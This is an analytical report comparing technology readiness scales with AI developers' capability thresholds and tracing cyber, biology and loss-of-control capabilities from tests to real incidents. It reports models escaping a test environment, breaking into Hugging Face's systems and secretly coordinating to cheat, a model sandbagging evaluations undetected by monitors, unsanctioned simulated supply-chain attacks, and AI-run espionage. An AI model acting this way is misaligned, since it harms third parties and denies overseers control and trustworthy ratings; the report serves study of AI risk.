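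They illustrate the levels with an imaginary satellite that learns to dock with another one. At level 7, the satellite practises in orbit with a partner simulated on the ground, so they can't collide. The definitions may need more work, though, because they contain an inconsistency that someone rating a real spacecraft would probably have noticed. The requirement for code at level 7 is word for word the same as at level 3, "early prototypes", although level 6 already requires code that meets every standard for flight.

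### RAIL, an automatic classifier

Vasquez and colleagues combined three of the earlier scales, including Lavin's and the Joint Research Centre's, into a nine-level scale that an AI model can apply to a written description. Their classifier, RAIL, runs a language model as a panel of eight experts. One expert gives a provisional level from 1 to 9 based on the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each look for one kind of problem, such as missing data or doubts about whether the project may legally use its data. Each can cap the level at 6 or 4, but only by quoting a passage that describes the problem. Ordinary code then applies this rule:

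level = min(e, c₁, …, c₆, r)

Here e is the provisional level and each c is an expert's cap, which is 9 if that expert found no problem. The last term, r, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. The eighth expert reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

They tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre, using a single language model, Qwen3:32B. No experts had rated the theses, so RAIL has no accuracy figure. The only results are comparisons between four set-ups:

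| Scale | Who rated | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankins's original | One model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| Joint Research Centre's | One model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Vasquez and colleagues' | One model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Vasquez and colleagues' | RAIL's panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

On the new scale, the panel gave eight theses the same level as the single model and lowered the other two from 5 to 4. In one of those two, about detecting tomatoes in images, the expert on data quality had found an acknowledgement that the test data contained far more examples of some categories than others. The single model had missed it. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single model.

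Vasquez and colleagues think the Joint Research Centre's scale made the model's ratings too high, because the model put six student projects at level 7. They are probably right, but lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and a panel with this many ways to lower a rating will tend to produce low ones.

Betancourt and colleagues tested the accuracy of an earlier tool, an assistant they built by training language models on about 2,500 examples of readiness ratings. They compared its ratings with those of experts on eight real prototypes. Vasquez and colleagues report that it matched the experts on four, was one level off on three, and was more than one level off on the last. Eight cases are very few, and the experts may have been wrong.

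### How a dangerous model can get a low rating

All these scales were designed to help people decide whether a system is reliable enough to use. That makes sense for a hospital or an air force, but a model with a low rating can still be dangerous.

A model that breaks into only 2% of company networks is still useful to an attacker who can try a hundred. Suppose a gang has trained such a model on stolen files. If its description mentioned the stolen data, it would get at most level 4 on RAIL, even after a hundred successful break-ins. It wouldn't meet Browne and Bailey's standard for justified confidence, because 98% of its attempts fail. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that a system should score around 99% on a benchmark before the result counts towards a readiness level, and the gang's model would score far lower.

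The alignment standard is even more misleading as a measure of danger. A model that switches off its own monitoring would fail the standard and be rated unready. That rating would be right for a buyer, but it would mislead anyone who took "unready" to mean "harmless", because the model failed for doing something dangerous.

RAIL's rule for borderline cases has the same problem. When the evidence fits two neighbouring levels, experts have to choose the lower one. This is cautious if the risk is buying something that doesn't work, but if the risk is that a model can already help someone make a pathogen, the cautious choice is the higher level.

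A scale for dangerous capabilities could still borrow a good deal from these scales. It could adopt the Joint Research Centre's rule of rating the best system anywhere, since one capable model is enough to cause harm, and its practice of stating how general a capability is. "Breaks into small companies that haven't updated their software" and "breaks into well-defended banks" would then get separate ratings. Switchbacks would let assessors lower a rating when defences improve. But the requirements for each level would have to describe how much harm someone could do with the model, as the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks do.

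## Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds based on the harm a model could cause. These frameworks have far fewer levels than NASA's scale. In the summer of 2026, one model reached the top level for cyberattack in OpenAI's framework.

### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself, with two capability levels for each, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

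Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets five "critical capability levels", one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and large-scale manipulation, and two for AI research. For each, it recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. In April 2026 the company added two lower levels for significant but less than severe risks, neither for cyberattack.

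Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. A model crosses one of its four thresholds if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, because an organisation relies on it heavily and gives it access to sensitive systems
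- fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. The other two companies define theirs like this, in plainer words:

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Required before release |
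| OpenAI, Critical | Either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal | Required during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before external release; "security level 2+" recommended for the weights |
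| Anthropic | No threshold | None tied to a cyber level |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Security level 2+ includes protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Suppose a model writes emails so convincing that thousands of unskilled criminals can trick office workers into giving up their passwords. This might cause severe harm and reach Google DeepMind's level, but OpenAI wouldn't call the model Critical because it hasn't found any previously unknown software flaws. Another model might find flaws in every major browser but cause little extra harm, because defenders use it to fix them first. Google DeepMind gives automated defence as one reason for not recommending even stronger security.

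### How thresholds differ from readiness levels

| | Readiness levels | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors rate | One version of a technology, for one use | One model's ability to cause or enable a kind of harm |
| Number of steps | Nine | Usually one or two per kind of harm |
| Test for each step | A documented test in a specified kind of environment | No fixed test; staff weigh evaluations, expert opinion and other evidence |
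| Time to the next step | No estimate | No estimate, though Google DeepMind sets alerts below its critical levels |
| What follows from a rating | Whatever the buyer or funder has decided | Stronger safeguards, or an argument that the existing ones are enough |

With so few steps, a model can improve a great deal without its rating changing. A longer scale might separate exploiting a known flaw in old software, breaking into a copy of a company's network, and breaking into a network that people are defending. Forecasters could give a probability for each and find out fairly soon how accurate they were. OpenAI's framework gives them only two cyberattack thresholds to forecast, High and Critical, and models may reach the two close together. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and by August it could no longer rule out Critical for its next model. This six-month gap is only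 one observation, and it depends partly on when OpenAI trained and tested its models.

Of these frameworks, Google DeepMind's comes closest to estimating a transition time. Its alerts are meant to go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the company tests its models every six months, their scores on a hacking test rise by about 10 points each time, and evaluators think the critical level is around 70. They would set the alert at 60 or lower. Setting the alert requires a forecast of how fast scores will rise, but outsiders can't check the forecast's accuracy because the framework gives no dates, probabilities or alert values.

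Anthropic's first policy had a more explicit safety margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms) between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because it didn't think evaluations were good enough to support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its public record of changes to the policy that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer.

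### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and assessments by experts. The notice gave no scores.

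OpenAI began to act before it was sure, pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Preparing for the higher level in this way makes more sense for a dangerous capability than the RAIL classifier's rule, which requires experts to choose the lower level when the evidence is unclear.

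OpenAI had reason to be careful because earlier that summer, during a hacking test, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

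The new precautions delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

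OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. As evidence for the rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this version, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

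Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that could run commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it meets the exact definition, which requires "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI describes success against one browser, one operating system and V8, but does not say how many systems the experts tried. A complete attack of a new kind would also qualify, but OpenAI describes none. The tests might justify level 6 on NASA's scale, since Astra attacked real software but nobody was defending it. OpenAI may well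 have had more evidence than it published, and treating Astra as Critical a little too early would have done fairly little harm.

### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after the first notice. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would also block some legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems.

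In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, and Sol refused 59%. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts against Astra would have an 83% chance of getting at least one through, so refusals aren't enough by themselves. OpenAI has other safeguards that can catch attackers the model fails to refuse.

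OpenAI also had to protect against Astra acting without permission. It built tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, with very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. The finding still matters for any system of thresholds because a model, unlike a solar array, might hide its abilities of its own accord and so get too low a rating and too few safeguards.

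The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so nobody outside the company can tell how it compares with another developer's levels. Developers' definitions of cyberattack thresholds differ enough on their own to support this objection.

### How measurable the thresholds are

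The definitions often use words that two assessors could interpret differently, such as "many", "severe" and "significantly". Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is especially hard to test directly because it depends on expected real-world harm. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps people break into a practice network, but they have to guess how many criminals would use the model and how well their victims would be protected. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

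Adding numbers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has more numbers than most. The threshold is crossed if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing more of the research. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double speed it would grow 81-fold.

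Anthropic has still had to clarify the definition twice since rewriting the policy in February 2026. Readers pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress, so the company ruled out that meaning in April. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. For example, suppose effective compute grew ninefold in a year, as it had in earlier years, but would have grown only threefold without AI's help. AI would have doubled the pace (two triplings instead of one), but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

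In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the release was right but argues that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and can't be relied on for Opus 5.

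Outside reviewers can help only if they see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is one of the more thorough outside reviews. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests of AI research and monitoring for signs of acceleration. An ordinary reader therefore couldn't check the report's conclusion.

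### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Some of Anthropic's changes made its policy less specific. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it no longer thought those abilities needed stronger safeguards at the level it had first chosen. It also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that its best tests changed often and that fixed ones could miss new risks or be too strict.

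In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before models reached that level. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is another reason not to give a whole model a single danger level, but it doesn't rule out a separate scale for each capability.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. Under an earlier edition, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to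 delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, because pausing alone might achieve little, but every company can make the same argument. Google DeepMind also lets staff consider whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. If all developers do this, the least careful one can lower the standard for everyone, which is the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, is positive about the new lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

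OpenAI changed its approach for a different reason. Most of its requirements for a High model applied at release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. In August 2026 it announced that it would extend its framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different safeguards for research, internal use and release.

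These changes make safeguards depend less on a single rating, which seems wise if ratings can be too low. The timing was awkward because the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold because it had learned something or because the old one had become inconvenient. Some revisions clearly fixed bad wording, and OpenAI's latest revisions are stricter. Others gave the developer more freedom just as its models were approaching the threshold. A forecaster can reduce the risk that a forecast's meaning will change by naming the exact version of the framework. "An Anthropic model will cross the AI research threshold by the end of 2027" could change meaning several times before then unless it specifies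 "the threshold in version 3.4". Somebody would still have to apply the old definition after Anthropic had stopped using it.

### Using a continuous score instead

Another approach is to track a continuous measure of capability. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and raise them as safety improves. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

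Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. If it assigned one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over those two words is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Companies could calculate it without arguing about what counts as "severe", but they would have to agree on a text that none of their models had been trained on, and on how to divide it into words or parts of words.

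A model's perplexity doesn't indicate what harm it could do. Two models might predict text equally well, but one might be much better at hacking because its developer trained it more on hacking after pretraining. OpenAI's proposal still has stages, and its first safety check would be about how well people can monitor a model. But OpenAI hasn't yet specified the limit or what would count as passing, which is the hardest part of defining the stages.

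Computing power is easier to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. A developer that makes its training three times as efficient can get an equally capable model from a third of the computing power. A limit based on computing power alone would therefore allow more capable models as algorithms improved.

An index that combines many benchmarks is closer to what forecasters want than a simple list of thresholds, which can't show small differences in progress. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models on one such index, AECI, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, according to a statement quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. That is about four weeks ahead of the trend and within the margin of error.

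Trends can also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted two years for a gain that took just over one. Growth in METR's measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024.

One reason for the difference may be that neither measure has equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability is like a thermometer, where every degree is the same size. Readiness levels have the same problem. Forecasters can still predict when a model will reach a given score, because they only need to recognise that score when it occurs. But "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if the steps are equal, which is awkward for Anthropic, whose research threshold depends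 on whether the pace of progress has doubled.

The harder problem is working out which score is dangerous. Suppose an index stands at 100 and rises by 14 points a year, and evaluators think models will be able to run a serious cyberattack at about 110. At that rate, models would reach 110 in nearly nine months. But if the dangerous score could be anywhere from 105 to 120, models could reach it in four to 17 months, even if the trend holds exactly. Evaluators can narrow that range only by testing for the dangerous ability itself.

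Stages leave out information needed to identify trends. Before August 2026, OpenAI's cyber ratings showed only that its best models were High, not how close they were to Critical. But a stage can specify an event that matters, such as a model taking over a computer through a well-protected browser. A forecaster could use scores to estimate when such an event will happen and a separate test to determine whether it has.

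## How AI capabilities have moved from tests to real harm

Each stage is defined by an event, so the dates of tests and incidents can show how long an AI capability took to move from one stage to the next. Enough tests and incidents now exist to try this for cyberattack, biology and loss of control (a model acting outside its developer's control).

### A five-stage ladder

This ladder is only an illustration, drawn up for the comparison that follows:

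| Stage | What someone has shown | Example from cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model has relevant knowledge, in question tests | It can explain a common kind of software flaw |
| 2 | A model, or a person using one, can do single steps in a laboratory setting | It gets into one deliberately vulnerable computer |
| 3 | It can do the whole task in a realistic test | It takes over a copy of a company's network |
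| 4 | There is a first documented real-world case | AI does most of the work in a break-in at a real company |
| 5 | People use it repeatedly in the real world | Authorities see such break-ins regularly |

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly charts dated developments in several fields as rungs of a ladder. However, the rungs mix research results, real-world uses and safeguards, so they don't form an ordered scale.

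Stages 4 and 5 would both be level 9 on NASA's scale. One successful mission is enough to show that a solar array works, but hundreds of AI-run attacks call for very different safeguards than a single attack does.

A case counts here only if AI did most of the work or measurably improved what people achieved. We date each stage by when the event happened, if that is known. A test date is the latest the capability could have emerged, since it may have existed before anyone tested for it.

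### Cyberattack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, at first by questioning them in chats. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Stage 1 has no clear date, but models had reached stage 2 by October 2024. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested 14 models on 15 hacking exercises and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus could complete complex ones without help. Both models had come out earlier that year, so they probably had the ability some months before the paper. AISI's expert-level exercises were harder, and no model could complete one before April 2025.

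Stage 4 came before stage 3. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the tool to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

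The AI also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Whether this was the first case depends on the definition. In June 2025 Anthropic had identified another attacker who used its AI for break-ins but directed it much more closely. The first break-in with help from AI therefore happened by June at the latest, and the first known campaign in which AI did most of the work came about three months later. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, so someone using a different model may have done either earlier.

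Models reached stage 3 in April 2026. AISI had built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The network was also an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

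The real espionage campaign came seven months before this test result, probably because the spies didn't need a model that could complete every step alone, as AISI's test required. They chose the targets, built the software that directed the AI, and made the difficult decisions themselves. A company that waited for stage 3 before preparing for stage 4 would have been far too late.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get the models to do.

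According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, so its true success rate on the Zero Energy network is very likely above 78%. But the network had no security team or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network took five months to build, and GPT-6 Astra had been public for about three months when AISI published the result.

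### The rise in attacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes attackers breaking into networks with software built to test network defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers often combine this software with cheap models that anyone can download. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and one such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

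That is good evidence for stage 5, but the date it began is uncertain. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 22 September nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 3 November experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Exploitation of software flaws and AI-assisted attacks are slightly different things, but the two statements suggest that the authorities can take a couple of months to notice that a stage has begun.

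In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse that covers 37 numbered groups or individuals, compared with one group in its espionage report. Misuse includes more than hacking, so this comparison only weakly supports the same date.

These are the intervals, to the nearest month:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single exercises, October 2024 | AI-run espionage, September 2025 | 11 months |
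| Single exercises, October 2024 | Whole simulated attack, April 2026 | 18 months |
| AI-run espionage, September 2025 | Rise in attacks, September 2026 | 12 months |
| Whole simulated attack, April 2026 | Rise in attacks, September 2026 | 5 months |

The last interval fits the expectation that criminals would start using a new hacking capability within months of the first convincing test. It also fits the speed at which downloadable models catch up. They were four to seven months behind the best private models in hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Four to seven months after April 2026 is August to November.

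This may be a coincidence, though. AISI warns that its figure for the lag doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that made them faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but gave them no new capability. The attackers may not have needed anything like Mythos Preview, and convenient software for directing the AI may have mattered more than the models.

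### Biology

By mid-2025 the best models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning, so biology had reached stage 1. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI also raised novices' accuracy on written tests from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

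Writing a good answer about laboratory work is different from doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this difference, a randomised trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, with a harmless virus as the end product.

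The study randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. The 77 people in the AI group had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

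The results look nothing like those of the written tests:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Written virology test, average score | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Written test on human pathogens, average score | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Laboratory trial: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Laboratory trial: all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Neither laboratory difference is statistically significant. For the core tasks, the ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

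The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the success rates. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a good argument for recording progress in stages, since the researchers would have missed the signs that AI was helping if they had recorded only who finished.

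Several things may explain why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn manual skills by watching someone. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. A longer course in using AI might have changed this, as the participants had only four hours of training.

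AI can also avoid the need for manual skill by controlling a laboratory robot. In *ABC-Bench* (June 2026), a model wrote instructions for a robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine step in many laboratories. After the model corrected errors the researchers showed it, the instructions worked in all three attempts. That is enough for stage 2, but three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

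CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI models trained on DNA to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project required specialists, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

We don't know whether current models would get novices to stage 3. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and there seems to be no similar public trial of 2026 models. There also seems to be no documented biological attack with substantial help from AI. If we count from June 2025, when models already did very well on written tests, biology has gone at least 17 months without reaching stage 4.

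### Loss of control

Stage 1 hardly applies to loss of control, because a model can know how to escape from a test and never try. For stage 2, the evidence comes from models that break rules in artificial settings. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They took shortcuts and sometimes did things the rules explicitly prohibited.

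Stage 4 came soon afterwards. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, broken into Hugging Face's live systems and taken information that helped them cheat on the test.

The first warning signs appeared only weeks before the attack on another company. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, some models in training had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and had used shared computer systems to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

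Martin reports that over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. This repeated real-world behaviour puts this narrow kind of incident at stage 5. But in all of these cases, developers or evaluators had asked a model to hack something, and it went beyond the intended targets. A model that avoids its developer's control for months would be a much larger step, and there is no known case of one.

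A realistic test came only after the incidents. Before Astra's release in September, AISI placed it in simulated hacking tests where it could attack outside targets. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. The attacks harmed no one because the targets were also simulated.

In OpenAI's tests, which were based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol had attacked more often than Astra. AISI used different scenarios and turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. It's hard to tell which result is a better guide to real use, but either test alone would have misled people about which model was safer.

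### Remaining distance to harm

The same test result can indicate very different levels of danger, depending on who uses the model and what they still lack to cause harm. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's skills and resources to a ladder that has to reach it. A state laboratory already has most of the ladder, while a novice has very little of it. AI can add some rungs, such as explanations and computer code, but it can't supply materials or equipment.

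Suppose a harmful project has three steps, and a new model raises the chance of completing one of them from 10% to 90%. (The numbers are invented.) The steps are independent, so we can multiply the chances:

| Actor | Other two steps | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% each | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Expert team | 90% each | 8.1% | 72.9% |

AI makes the novice and the expert team each nine times as likely to succeed. The novice still almost always fails, but the expert team goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. An evaluation that reported only "ninefold uplift" would leave out this difference.

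Novices can still matter because there are so many of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, which would increase the number of people able to do so from 89,000 to about 980,000. The second is helping with satisfactory plans for an attack.

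In this scenario, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year to about 1%. Righetti assumes that about 20% of attacks would start an epidemic, so these figures imply roughly one attempt every 19 years instead of one every 130. The risk rises less than the number of capable people does because very few of them would ever try.

These estimates are extremely uncertain. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%. The exercise is useful because it shows which assumptions people disagree about and which trial results would be alarming.

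Hong and colleagues' trial gives some evidence about the first threshold. The success rate on the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a rough 95% interval of −9 to +6 points for the difference. A rise of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025, although the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

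### When scores are too high or too low

Tests that leave out the difficult parts of real work make models look too capable. *LABBench2* (2026) made an older biology test more realistic by requiring models to write their own answers and find information in papers and files. Their accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. A model can also get a high score by cheating, without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

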